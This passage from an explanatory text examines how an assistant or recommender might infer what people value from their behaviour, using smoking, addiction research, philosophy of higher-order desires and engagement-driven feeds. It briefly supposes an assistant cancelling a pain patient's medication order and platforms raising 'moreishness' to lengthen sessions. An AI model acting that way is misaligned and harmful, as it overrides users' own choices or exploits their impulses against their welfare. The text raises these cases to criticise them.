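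If stopping would instead raise her well-being to 5, smoking would be lowering it by 2 points. Someone who compared smokers with nonsmokers would see 3 and 7 in both cases. A cheerful smoker can also be making a mistake, for example if she is at 8 and would be at 9 without cigarettes.

In surveys, smokers report being less happy than nonsmokers. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan 2002) reports that, in American survey data, 15 percent of smokers described themselves as "not too happy", compared with 9 percent of nonsmokers. Gruber and Mullainathan acknowledge that this may only mean that unhappy people are more likely to smoke.

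To learn whether Dana would be better off smoking less, we need to know the causal effect of smoking less on well-being. Researchers have measured the effect of quitting social media by paying people to leave it. But Wu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Smoking Cessation and Changes in Anxiety and Depression in Adults*, consider it infeasible to randomly assign smokers to quit or continue. Studies of smoking therefore rely on changes in taxes and laws, or on people who quit by choice.

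### Cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada

As in the earlier examples, a cigarette tax immediately harms a rational addict but can help a present-biased smoker. However, a smoker who is naive about this bias won't see the tax as helpful and will feel worse off at first.

Gruber and Mullainathan tested these predictions with surveys of 36,421 Americans between 1973 and 1998 and 100,663 Canadians between 1985 and 1998. States and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times, so the researchers could compare places where taxes rose with places where they didn't. They couldn't simply follow the average happiness of smokers, because a tax changes who smokes. If the unhappiest smokers quit, the remaining ones look happier even though nobody's mood has changed. They instead predicted each person's probability of smoking from characteristics such as age, sex, education and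 income, and estimated

$$H = \delta T + \theta P + \gamma\,(T \times P) + \text{controls}$$

Here $H$ records whether the person is unhappy, $T$ is the tax, and $P$ is the predicted probability of smoking. The number $\gamma$ measures how much more the tax affects likely smokers than unlikely ones.

Cigarette taxes seemed to make likely smokers happier. For each extra cent of tax, unhappiness among likely smokers fell by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada, relative to likely nonsmokers. At that rate, a 50-cent tax in the United States would reduce a smoker's risk of unhappiness by about as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top quarter.

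An effect this large is hard to believe. Gruber and Mullainathan estimate that a 10-cent tax reduces smoking by 6 percent and unhappiness among smokers by about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the tax makes 6 in every 100 smokers quit. If they are as likely to be unhappy as other smokers, only about one of the six was unhappy before the tax, so quitting can reduce unhappiness by at most 0.9 points. The rest of the reduction would have to come from smokers who cut down without quitting, unless the people who quit were unusually unhappy or the estimate reflects something other than the tax.

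Gruber and Mullainathan checked several other explanations, including government spending of the tax revenue and benefits to smokers' families, and none accounted for the result. A more basic difficulty is that a tax can also make a rational smoker happier in the long run. Suppose quitting would lower Dana's well-being by 2 points for a year and raise it by half a point in every later year. If each year counts for 0.75 as much as the one before, the later gains are worth

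$$0.5 \times (0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + \dots) = 1.5$$

to her today, less than the 2 points she would lose. By her own standards she is right to keep smoking, and a tax that made her quit would harm her. Yet a survey three years later would find her happier.

To deal with this, Gruber and Mullainathan looked at changes between successive Canadian surveys. When a province's cigarette tax rose, unhappiness fell among the quarter of people most likely to smoke and did not clearly change among the quarter least likely to. But the surveys were at least a year apart, so a rational smoker could have gone through the worst of quitting between surveys.

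### Prices and smoking bans in Europe

Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, used a similar method on a much larger sample and found that higher prices made smokers less satisfied. Their data cover 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions, who rated their life satisfaction on a four-point scale between 1990 and 2011. For someone with a predicted smoking probability of one, a 50 percent price rise lowered satisfaction by about 0.09 points. For the quarter of people most likely to smoke, the estimated loss was 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant. About half of that group smoked, so it is only a rough stand-in for smokers.

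Odermatt and Stutzer also studied smoking bans in workplaces, bars and restaurants. The bans had no clear effect on likely smokers in general, but satisfaction rose by about 0.09 points among people whose characteristics resembled those of smokers who had tried and failed to quit in the past year. The estimate fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed each group in each country to follow its own trend over time.

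Odermatt and Stutzer think these results support theories in which cues trigger smoking. A ban removes many cues, while a higher price doesn't help someone who ignores prices in hot mode. In a 2006 survey, people in countries with bans were almost 30 percentage points less likely to be exposed to smoke in bars and restaurants, while higher prices were not associated with less exposure. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory also predicts that a ban can help when a tax doesn't.

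However, other theories can explain the same results. A tax worth half a unit leaves the present-biased Dana with $6 - 0.5 - 5 = +0.5$ from smoking tonight, so she still smokes and is poorer. She gains only from a tax high enough to stop her. In Odermatt and Stutzer's data, prices had no systematic relationship with whether people smoked, so many smokers may have kept smoking and paid more, as Dana does. The benefit from bans doesn't prove irrationality either. In Laibson's model, a perfectly rational smoker may be glad to avoid cues that make not smoking unpleasant.

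The disagreement with the North American study remains unexplained. Odermatt and Stutzer suggest that Gruber and Mullainathan may have attributed the effects of smoking bans to taxes, because they didn't control for bans. But leaving bans out of the European analysis did not make taxes look beneficial there. Or smoking may carry more stigma in North America, so that people there gain more by quitting. Odermatt and Stutzer also cite a 2013 American study in which Brodeur found that taxes affected the life satisfaction of smokers and nonsmokers about equally. With results this mixed, an assistant can't conclude from the tax studies whether making cigarettes more expensive would help Dana.

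### Mood after quitting

People who quit smoking usually feel better afterwards than people who continue. *An application of the stress-diathesis model* describes a review of 102 studies in which quitters improved more on every measure of mental health, including anxiety, depression and stress. Wu and colleagues cite a difference of 0.30 standard deviations for depression. For comparison, *An application of the stress-diathesis model* gives the effect of antidepressants as 0.11 for mild depression and 0.47 for severe depression. But the antidepressant figures come from randomized trials, whereas the quitters chose to quit.

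Wu and colleagues examined this problem using data on 4,260 American smokers from a trial of medicines for quitting. Only 479 of them stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24. After adjustment for factors such as age, nicotine dependence and psychiatric history, those who quit scored 0.40 points lower on anxiety and 0.47 points lower on depression than those who continued, on scales from 0 to 21. These differences are too small to matter much clinically. Both groups improved during the trial, and most of the improvement occurred whether or not people quit. Average anxiety fell from 4.3 to 2.3 among those who kept smoking and from 3.8 to 1.5 among those who stopped. About a quarter of the participants had no usable final score.

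The trial also allowed a comparison that doesn't depend on who chose to quit, because the researchers assigned the medicines at random. About 13 percent of participants on a medicine quit, compared with 7 percent on a placebo. If the medicines affect mood only by helping people quit, any difference in mood between the groups must come from the additional quitters. This method suggested that quitting *raised* depression by 1.48 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.67 to 3.63. The estimate is imprecise because only about 6 in 100 participants quit because of the medicines. Even if quitting improved their mood by half a point, the average for everyone given a medicine would change by only 0.03 points.

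Selection can also occur after people quit. Taylor, McNeill and Aveyard (2015), in *Does deterioration in mental health after smoking cessation predict relapse to smoking?*, raise the possibility that people who feel better after quitting stay off cigarettes, while those who feel worse start again. Suppose quitting raises well-being by 2 points for half of those who try it and lowers it by 2 for the other half, who then relapse. A study of the successful quitters would find a gain of 2, although the average effect of quitting was zero. We would expect the same pattern if smokers were rational, since those who benefit from quitting would quit and the others would not.

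*What if I fail?* (Crabb, Allen and Taylor, 2025) reviewed 62 studies with 36,150 participants to find out what happens to people who try to quit smoking and fail. Depression and anxiety each improved by about 0.2 standard deviations more in people who quit than in those who failed, but those who failed did not get worse on average. This is some reassurance for an assistant that encourages Dana to try again. It is weaker evidence that trying does no harm, because few studies compare people who fail with people who never try, and smokers who join a study when they are feeling low might have improved anyway.

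These reviews include only studies that measured mood at least six weeks after quitting, so that withdrawal would not distort the results. But withdrawal is a large part of what deters a rational addict from quitting. Most participants had also volunteered for help with quitting, so their experience may not apply to a smoker like Omar who doesn't want to stop.

### What a happiness rating measures

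Even a perfect estimate of how smoking affects reported happiness would not settle whether a person's utility ranks options by happiness. Gruber and Mullainathan argue that happiness ratings contain information about well-being. People who rate themselves as happy smile more, and others tend to judge them happier. The ratings are also related to heart rate, blood pressure and activity in parts of the brain. But they are sensitive to passing moods and to the order of the questions. For example, people report less happiness if they have just answered questions about dating.

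This kind of noise tends to average out over thousands of people, but other problems don't. A rating might describe how someone feels today or how she expects her whole life to go. Gruber and Mullainathan say the distinction doesn't matter for their purposes because they need only the direction of the effect. Yet in the example of the impatient smoker, quitting raises her later mood but lowers the total she cares about when she chooses. So the direction depends on what the rating measures and when the survey takes place.

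Happiness ratings also understate the harm of smoking because they don't count the years of life it takes away. If Dana rates her happiness at 6 for forty years as a smoker and would have rated it at 6 for fifty years as a nonsmoker, an annual survey would show no difference while she was alive and would not include her after she died.

Odermatt and Stutzer see an advantage in asking people about their overall satisfaction, because each person then decides how to weigh present pleasure against keeping to her long-term plans, and the analyst doesn't have to adopt the long-run criterion. But people can knowingly choose something that makes them less happy, such as caring for a sick parent. An assistant that treats a low rating as evidence against a choice has to assume that the person was trying to be happy, and that assumption is part of an observation model.

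### Can the rational theory fit any pattern?

One reason to doubt the theory of rational addiction is that it can easily explain both happy and unhappy smokers. The economist Ole Rogeberg argues that such theories are impossible to refute and rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions, which economists defend with a new story whenever they need one. He concludes that the theories explain addiction poorly and are poor guides to what benefits addicts.

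Becker and Murphy's article gives some support to this criticism. Their basic model implies that people who have never smoked all start with a consumption stock of zero. They call this unattractive, and let events in a person's life add to the stock directly. To explain binges, they add a second stock. In their example of overeating, "eating capital" makes a person want to eat more, while weight makes her want to eat less. Eating capital builds up and wears off faster than weight, so she overeats until her weight catches up, then diets until it has fallen enough for the cycle to restart. If economists can add a stock to the model for each new pattern, fitting the pattern is weak evidence that the person is maximizing anything.

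Statistical tests of the theory can also indicate addiction where there is none. In 2004 the economists Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test to milk and showed that this tends to happen when researchers use data on total consumption instead of data on individuals.

The philosopher Jon Elster argues instead that the theory's view of preferences is incoherent, and that it conflicts with many addicts' ambivalence and their wish for more self-control. His point about self-control is harder to answer than the charge that addicts are unhappy, because stress can explain why a smoker is miserable but not why she would pay to lose the option of smoking.

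Becker and Murphy don't claim their theory explains everything addicts do, and they defend it by the number of predictions it makes. It predicts that people will react to announced price rises, respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones, and use more now if they expect stress later. These predictions could prove false, so Rogeberg's charge is too strong if it applies to the whole theory. But predicting demand correctly wouldn't show that addiction serves people's interests, since present-biased smokers also look ahead.

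Rival theories are flexible too. An analyst can explain the smoking of almost any cigarette as a response to a cue, or almost any plan to quit as a sign of present bias. A fair test must state in advance what would count against each theory. If smokers felt better immediately after losing access to cigarettes, without compensation, new information or an easier way to quit, that would be strong evidence against plain rational addiction. None of the studies of taxes, bans or quitting observed this directly.

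### When the drug relieves a real problem

Becker and Murphy's argument is most convincing when a drug relieves a problem that would exist without it. Marta, a hypothetical patient with constant nerve pain, takes a strong painkiller every day and says she hates depending on it. Her well-being is 3 with the drug and 2 without it, while her friends, who have no pain, are at 7. An assistant that noticed her unhappiness and her daily use might cancel her repeat order. That would be wrongful override, and her well-being would be a point lower every day. A treatment that cured the pain might raise her well-being to 6, and she could then stop taking the drug without anyone making her.

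Many people believe that smoking similarly relieves stress and other symptoms of poor mental health. *Metabolomic and gut microbial biomarkers of smoking cessation treatment* calls this the *self-medication hypothesis* and reports that the evidence points the other way. Wu and colleagues explain that smokers might be mistaken because the next cigarette relieves distress that smoking itself caused, the irritability and anxiety that set in as nicotine levels fall after a cigarette. In their study, quitting was associated with a larger fall in depression among people with a history of psychiatric disorders (0.60 points) than among people without one (0.32), which is the opposite of what we would expect if cigarettes were treating psychiatric symptoms.

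These are averages, and some smokers may get relief that lasts beyond withdrawal. An assistant couldn't identify them by watching a single evening without cigarettes, because Dana would feel worse whether she was treating an underlying problem or only withdrawing from nicotine. Several weeks later, withdrawal distress should have faded, while an underlying problem would probably remain. But someone like Marta would be in pain throughout such a trial, so the assistant shouldn't start one without her agreement.

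## Willing and unwilling addicts

Marta hates depending on her painkiller, but she still wants to take it. People often have attitudes like this towards their own desires, and an assistant might learn something from these attitudes that it wouldn't learn from choices and moods. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used three imaginary drug addicts to explain such attitudes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

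A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something, such as Dana's desire for a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. A person's *will*, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that actually moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a *second-order volition*.

A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, so that he understands them better, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

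### Three addicts with the same record

Frankfurt's three addicts have the same physical addiction, and all take the drug whenever they crave it. The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition, and if his craving faded he would try to restore it. The *wanton* has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him.

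An analyst who sees only what these people consume can't tell them apart, however long the record is.

An unwilling addict would take a pill that painlessly removed the craving for good, and a willing addict would refuse it. A wanton would do whatever he most felt like at the moment, so he might refuse the pill one day and take it the next. Unlike a commitment choice, the pill would appeal even to an unwilling smoker who naively expects to quit without help. No such pill exists, and real medicines are a less reliable test because people may refuse them over side effects or doubts that they work.

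A medical diagnosis also doesn't show whether an addict is willing. According to *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, a diagnosis of substance use disorder requires at least two features from a list within a year, and wanting or failing to cut down is only one of them. Someone could be diagnosed because they have strong cravings and drug use takes up much of their time, and still be a willing addict.

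Frankfurt made his addicts' cravings irresistible to keep the example simple. Real smokers respond to prices and rewards, so an unwilling smoker will probably abstain on some evenings. But a willing smoker may also skip an evening, perhaps because she has a cold, so a few gaps in the record don't show that a smoker is unwilling.

### Ranking preferences as well as cigarettes

Most models of choice give a person a single ranking of her options. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen both proposed adding a ranking of preferences, Jeffrey in a 1974 article called "Preferences among Preferences" and Sen in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". Write $S$ for smoking and $A$ for abstaining. Tonight Dana prefers to smoke, so $S \succ A$. If she is unwilling, she also has the preference

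$$(A \succ S) \;\succ^{*}\; (S \succ A)$$

where $\succ^{*}$ ranks preferences instead of actions. In Jeffrey's approach, having a preference is one more state of affairs that a person can like or dislike. Dana can therefore prefer smoking and wish that she didn't, without contradicting herself.

Sen's *meta-ranking* is a ranking of complete preference rankings. Suppose Dana can smoke, use a nicotine patch or do without nicotine. She now prefers cigarettes, which is the preference she least wants to have. She would most like to prefer doing without nicotine and, failing that, to prefer the patch. An assistant that knew this could suggest the patch as a second best. The three options can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can themselves be ordered in 720 ways. Dana's purchases are compatible with all 720, since they show at most how she ranks the options themselves.

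A preference between preferences still leaves out something that matters for Marta. To include it, let $V(m, a)$ be how much a person, on reflection, values an evening with motive $m$ (craving or no craving) and action $a$. The table compares two versions of Dana with Omar, who is content to smoke. All three smoke every evening.

| Evening | Dana as a rational addict | Dana as an unwilling smoker | Omar |
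|---|---|---|---|
| Craves a cigarette and smokes | −8 | −4 | +1.5 |
| Craves a cigarette and abstains | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no craving and abstains | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The numbers come from earlier examples, except that the unwilling smoker gains an extra point when she does not have the craving. Only comparisons within a column matter.

Both versions of Dana would rather not crave cigarettes. Once the craving is there, the rational addict wants to satisfy it, because −8 is better than −10, but the unwilling smoker doesn't want to. In Frankfurt's terms, both have a second-order desire to be free of the craving, but only the unwilling smoker has a second-order volition against acting on it. Marta resembles the rational addict, since she wishes she didn't need the painkiller but wants to take it while she is in pain.

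An assistant should therefore ask Dana whether she would like to be rid of the craving and, separately, whether she wants to smoke if she craves a cigarette tonight. If she answers yes to both, she would welcome treatment, but taking away tonight's pack would leave her 2 units worse off.

### Why a higher-order desire should count

A second-order desire is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the desire it concerns. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. Dana might want to resist cigarettes, and also wish that she worried less about her health and could smoke in peace. That wish is a third-order desire, and she could have a fourth-order attitude towards it. Each new level adds another desire to the conflict, but no reason why that desire should settle it.

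Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, which leaves no room for further questions at higher levels. Watson objects that stopping there is arbitrary. And if the decisive commitment is what matters, the levels seem unnecessary, since Dana could commit herself directly to not smoking. Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and only later, if at all, ask which of their desires they want to act on.

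In his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compared making the commitment with checking a sum. Someone who has checked her arithmetic and has no remaining doubts may reasonably stop, because she expects further checks to give the same answer. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt's focus shifted over the course of his articles from how a person's desires relate to her higher-order volitions to whether she identifies wholeheartedly with some of those higher-order attitudes. Frankfurt later explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction in which a person has no active interest in changing her commitment.

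The comparison with arithmetic answers the objection that stopping is arbitrary, but it helps less with Dana. She may feel certain on Monday that she wants to quit and equally certain on Tuesday evening that she doesn't. A sum also has a correct answer that other people can check. In his 1971 article, Frankfurt allows that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. He wanted to explain which desires are a person's own, so an assistant that uses his distinction to decide what is good for Dana needs a further normative assumption.

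Watson instead distinguishes what a person wants from what she *values*. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

Wanting and valuing overlap, because people often value satisfying an appetite. Most of us would feel a loss if we never felt hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules. Watson mentions that smokers can enjoy a cigarette after a fine meal in a way that makes no sense to someone who has never wanted one. If Dana would miss her craving as she would miss her appetite for food, she probably values smoking. She may be smoking only to relieve the craving if she would be as glad to lose it as to lose a headache.

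Watson's account avoids the regress, since values are first-order, but it requires people to know what they value. He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent plan of life they could put into words. If an assistant asked Dana for hers, she might make one up on the spot.

### Shame, convention and caring

Dana's wish to quit might also come from other people's disapproval. Watson gives the example of someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong. He may feel guilty about leaving his marriage even though he now sees no justification for staying. His guilt can look like a value judgment, but it comes from his upbringing. Similarly, Dana may feel ashamed of smoking because her parents called it a filthy habit, even though she sees nothing wrong with it when she thinks about it.

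Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder go further in *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999), arguing that even a person's considered judgment may represent her poorly. They discuss people who do the right thing against their own moral convictions. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but helps him instead. If only Huck's conscious judgment represented him, he would deserve no credit for helping Jim. On their *whole self* view, praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action fit with the rest of someone's personality. A motive fits well if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep motives.

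Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lesson Arpaly draws from it. But Arpaly's argument requires only that someone like the Huck she describes could exist, so it doesn't depend on her reading of the novel. Applying her whole self view to addiction is harder, because the view concerns praise and blame, and a deep motive can still be bad for the person who has it. The view does give an assistant a reason to look beyond what Dana says. If evenings on the balcony are when she sees her friends and feels most like herself, her smoking may fit her personality better than a resolution she adopted to please her sister. But her fear of dying young may be just as deep.

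The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska bases a person's own attitudes on *caring*, a lasting emotional involvement with something. Someone who cares about her garden worries during a drought, is relieved when it rains and makes plans for the spring. Caring doesn't require her to reflect on her desires, so Jaworska can say that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease have attitudes of their own. An addict whom Frankfurt would class as a wanton may care deeply about seeing his daughter grow up, although he has never asked himself whether he wants to be moved by his craving. An assistant that asked him only about his second-order desires would miss how much he cares about her growing up.

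*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* contrasts theories based on what a person truly cares about with those of Frankfurt and Watson, which rely on what she consciously endorses. On Frankfurt's or Watson's view, the assistant should ask Dana what she thinks of her smoking. If caring matters more, the assistant should also notice what she worries about, what she protects and what she gives up other things for.

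### What people with addictions say

Researchers in Sydney asked people with addictions directly about their values. They recruited 69 people through a detoxification service and a clinic that prescribes opioid substitutes, interviewed them, and tried to interview them again each year for three years. *Addiction and living in the shadow of death* (2023) gives their ages as 23 to 64. About 70 percent were men, and many had no job or permanent home. Most were dependent on alcohol (32 people) or opioids (35), and a few used amphetamines.

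In *Pleasure and Addiction*, Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013) used these interviews to test a claim by the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu that addictive desires are simply strong appetites for pleasure. Some participants said they took drugs mainly for pleasure, and they ranked hedonism as their most important value on a questionnaire. But even they tended to doubt that drugs helped them live a pleasant life in the long run. One woman with an alcohol problem enjoyed her job and often went to festivals, but drank so much that she couldn't remember many of the good times.

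Other participants had enjoyed the drug at first but no longer did, and said that using it was now a chore or a way to relieve craving. Some said they had never enjoyed it. One barely remembered starting to use drugs and mostly remembered trying to stop. The theory that people can want something without liking it would explain why such people continue, and Kennett and colleagues think it fits them better than an appetite for pleasure does.

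Only a few participants come close to Frankfurt's willing addict. One called herself a "willing addict" and said she had only ever wanted to become an addict. But Kennett and colleagues think her attitude had more to do with status than pleasure, since her relatives used and sold drugs and admired her ability to get prescriptions. Another participant said two years on heroin were among the best of his life and he would never regret them, but he stopped because of the consequences. He rejected any future use, so an assistant would have been wrong to treat his fond memories as a reason to offer him more heroin.

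Kennett and colleagues conclude that at least some severely addicted people act compulsively, against what they like and what they value. This conclusion relies on these people's own accounts. Foddy and Savulescu distrust such accounts because people who claim to be helpless attract less blame than people who say they use drugs because they enjoy them. The psychiatrist Theodore Dalrymple noticed that his patients talked about suffering when they described their addiction to him, but about pleasure when they described it to each other.

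Kennett and colleagues reply that both descriptions may be sincere, since people think of pleasure when they are among other users and of damaged health when they are with a doctor. Friends also press people to keep using. One participant said that nobody would share drugs with them during withdrawal, but that everyone offered after six months clean. To reduce any pressure they themselves created, the interviewers presented themselves as philosophers with no stake in treatment. That makes deliberate lying less likely, but people can also come to believe the stories that excuse them.

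A more serious limitation is that the researchers found all their participants through treatment services. People who are content with their drug use have less reason to go there, so we can't estimate from the interviews how common willing addicts are. The interviews do show that many people who continue to use drugs give detailed accounts of not valuing their drug use, which is hard to explain if continued use always reflects what someone values.

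Repeated failure to quit also doesn't show that someone's wish to quit is weak. Snoek, Levy and Kennett (2016), in *Strong-willed but not successful*, found that most of their 69 participants considered themselves strong-willed, and that those who did were no more likely to be recovering than those who didn't. Participants in stable recovery named more strategies, such as ways of controlling their surroundings. They may have learned some of these strategies through recovery, or become more eager to talk about them, so the interviews don't prove that the strategies caused their recovery. Still, an assistant could help an unwilling smoker more by suggesting that she keep cigarettes out of the house than by asking her to try harder.

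Ambivalence can appear within one person's account. *Narrative identity in addictive disorders* describes a study in which people with gambling or drug problems used more active language when explaining how they had kept up the behavior, and more passive language when describing how they lost control. An analyst who read only one part of an account could take the speaker for a willing or an unwilling addict, depending on the part.

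### Craving, resignation and rationalization

Even a sincere answer can mislead an assistant if it came from something other than Dana's values, such as a craving. Watson describes desires that make a person think their object is worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. He contrasts these with hunger, since most people still agree after a good dinner that it is worth eating when they are hungry.

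The assistant could therefore ask Dana, while she is calm at her desk, whether a cigarette is worth having on evenings when she craves one. If she says yes, her evening endorsement doesn't depend on the craving. If she says no and regrets being so easily persuaded the night before, the craving probably influenced her evening answer. But she could be forgetting how bad the craving feels, so this test works best if the assistant asks about an evening she remembers well.

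A person may also stop wanting what she believes she can't have. After five failed attempts to quit, Dana might tell her assistant that she is a smoker and happy to be one. McConnell and Snoek argue in *The Importance of Self-Narration in Recovery from Addiction* (2018) that people come to identify with the parts of their life stories that others keep confirming. Once someone's story as an addict is established, recovery can seem implausible and even alien to her. She may then prefer to keep living a story she disvalues because it at least represents who she thinks she is.

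People who have given up hope are a problem for Frankfurt's later theory, because they may have no active interest in changing. Many participants in *Addiction and living in the shadow of death* had stopped making plans, often because they had seen friends die and weren't sure they would live much longer themselves. One man's only long-term goal was to stay alive. An assistant that found no plan to quit in such a person's messages could mistake despair for contentment.

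Asking whether a smoker would take an imaginary pill that is certain to end the craving can help distinguish resignation from real willingness, because it removes any doubt about succeeding. If Dana says she is happy to smoke but would take the pill, she has probably given up on quitting but still wants to quit. Frankfurt's willing addict would refuse it. A smoker whose whole identity depends on smoking might also refuse, so accepting the pill is more informative than refusing it.

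Rationalization is harder to detect because people believe their own rationalizations. In *Insights from individuals successfully recovered from cannabis use disorder*, 25.2 percent of participants attributed their recovery partly to overcoming denial or self-deception. Some of them may have sincerely endorsed their cannabis use at the time. But the study included only people who had recovered, so it would have left out people who examined their use honestly and decided to continue. Someone who has changed her mind may also describe her old opinion as denial even if it was reasonable when she held it.

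One way to check whether Dana is rationalizing is to see what happens when the reason she gives no longer applies. Suppose she says she smokes to cope with her job. If she smokes just as much during a two-week vacation, and now says it helps her enjoy her free time, she may be inventing reasons to fit the habit. The same test applies to her reasons for quitting. If she says cigarettes cost too much but is no happier to smoke free ones from a friend, the price was probably not what bothered her.

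### Asking again at different times

Asking people the same question repeatedly can show whether an attitude lasts. *Patients' goals when initiating long-acting injectable buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder* reports on up to five interviews with each patient starting buprenorphine, an opioid medicine. Patients generally gave the same or very similar goals each time. One man said in four interviews that he wanted to be drug-free, although he had been removed from treatment in between. Another patient repeatedly said that he wanted to stay on a maintenance dose. These goals seem settled, and they differ enough that an assistant shouldn't assume every patient wants abstinence.

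An assistant could ask more often and record whether the person was craving the drug at the time. Suppose Dana says she would rather not be moved by her craving in 90 percent of her answers when she is calm and in 30 percent when she craves a cigarette. If she craves cigarettes for 2 of her 16 waking hours and the assistant asks at random times, it will count her as unwilling in

$$\tfrac{14}{16} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{16} \times 0.3 \approx 0.83$$

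of her answers. If it asks only when she opens the shopping app, and she is craving a cigarette on 80 percent of those occasions, the share falls to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. The majority changes from unwilling to willing although Dana hasn't changed at all. The assistant should therefore report her answers separately for each state instead of taking a vote.

If she gives the same answer when she is calm, craving, tired and cheerful, we can rule out a passing craving as its source. If her answer changes gradually with each failed attempt to quit, that would suggest resignation. Answers that vary without any pattern might mean that, like a wanton, she has no settled view, or that the question confuses her.

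Asking Dana repeatedly, like repeatedly offering her a commitment contract, can't reveal an influence that is always present, such as shame about smoking that she has felt since childhood. She may also give the same answer because she remembers what she said last time. Asking several times a day could change her attitude by reminding her of cigarettes or making her feel that she ought to want to quit.

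When Dana's answers differ between states, the assistant still has to decide which to act on. Kennett and colleagues favor the reflective ones, arguing that autonomy requires a person to remember her past and plan for her future. That is a reason to give more weight to what Dana says at her desk, provided she takes her evenings into account. It wouldn't justify overriding Omar, who can plan for his future and plans to keep smoking.

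## Digital services that infer value from use

Most digital services record what people do and offer them more of it, without asking which of their desires they endorse. A *recommender*, the program that picks the posts in a feed or the next video, is therefore a preference learner, and its observation model is often that more use means more value. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of *engagement*, such as replying to a post, sharing it or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Under this observation model, even an angry reply counts as evidence that the person wanted to see the post.

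Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a service that infers value from use to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. In the second case, refilling the bowl is a mistake even though the host means well, and a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could make the same mistake.

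### A user with two systems

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. If a video appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that impulse may keep the user there too long.

Suppose Dana watches short videos in the evening. While she is interested, each is worth $\bar v = 1.5$ units to her, and the best other use of the same time is worth $W = 1$. After each video there is a probability $q = 0.9$ that she is still interested. The probability that a video carries her on to the next by impulse is $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. If she opens the app, the expected number of videos $T$ and their expected net value $S$ are

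$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

She is interested for 10 videos on average and gains half a unit from each, for a total of 5. Each video she watches on impulse after that lowers that total by 1, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Videos per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
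| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform changed its feed and Dana's sessions lengthened from 10 videos to 14, it could not tell from session length whether she had gained 2 units or lost 4. In the last row, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. For Dana, that level is about 0.83, and she watches 15 videos. The platform would see her use climb steadily as moreishness increased, then drop to zero.

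That warning depends on Dana knowing what the app does to her. If she is naive and believes that $p$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she expects to gain 1 unit and opens the app every evening. She then watches 19 videos on average and loses 4 units. Her record would look better to the platform than any in the table.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose each video's value rises to $1.5 + 0.4p$. Dana's net value is then 6 at $p = 0.5$, up from 5 at $p = 0$. But a platform that maximized session length would raise $p$ to about 0.9, and Dana would watch nearly 19 videos and gain nothing.

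A short pause after each video could help distinguish the cases. If it gave the reflective system time to decide, sessions with the moreish feed would fall from 14 videos to 10, while sessions with the interesting one would stay at 14. This test assumes the pause doesn't annoy Dana into leaving. It also treats the reflective system's preferences as her real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

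### Ratings and return visits

Other researchers try to separate value from impulse with additional data. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an *enrichment*, its inherent value to the user, and a *temptation*, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose Dana puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation:

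| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Celebrity clips | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
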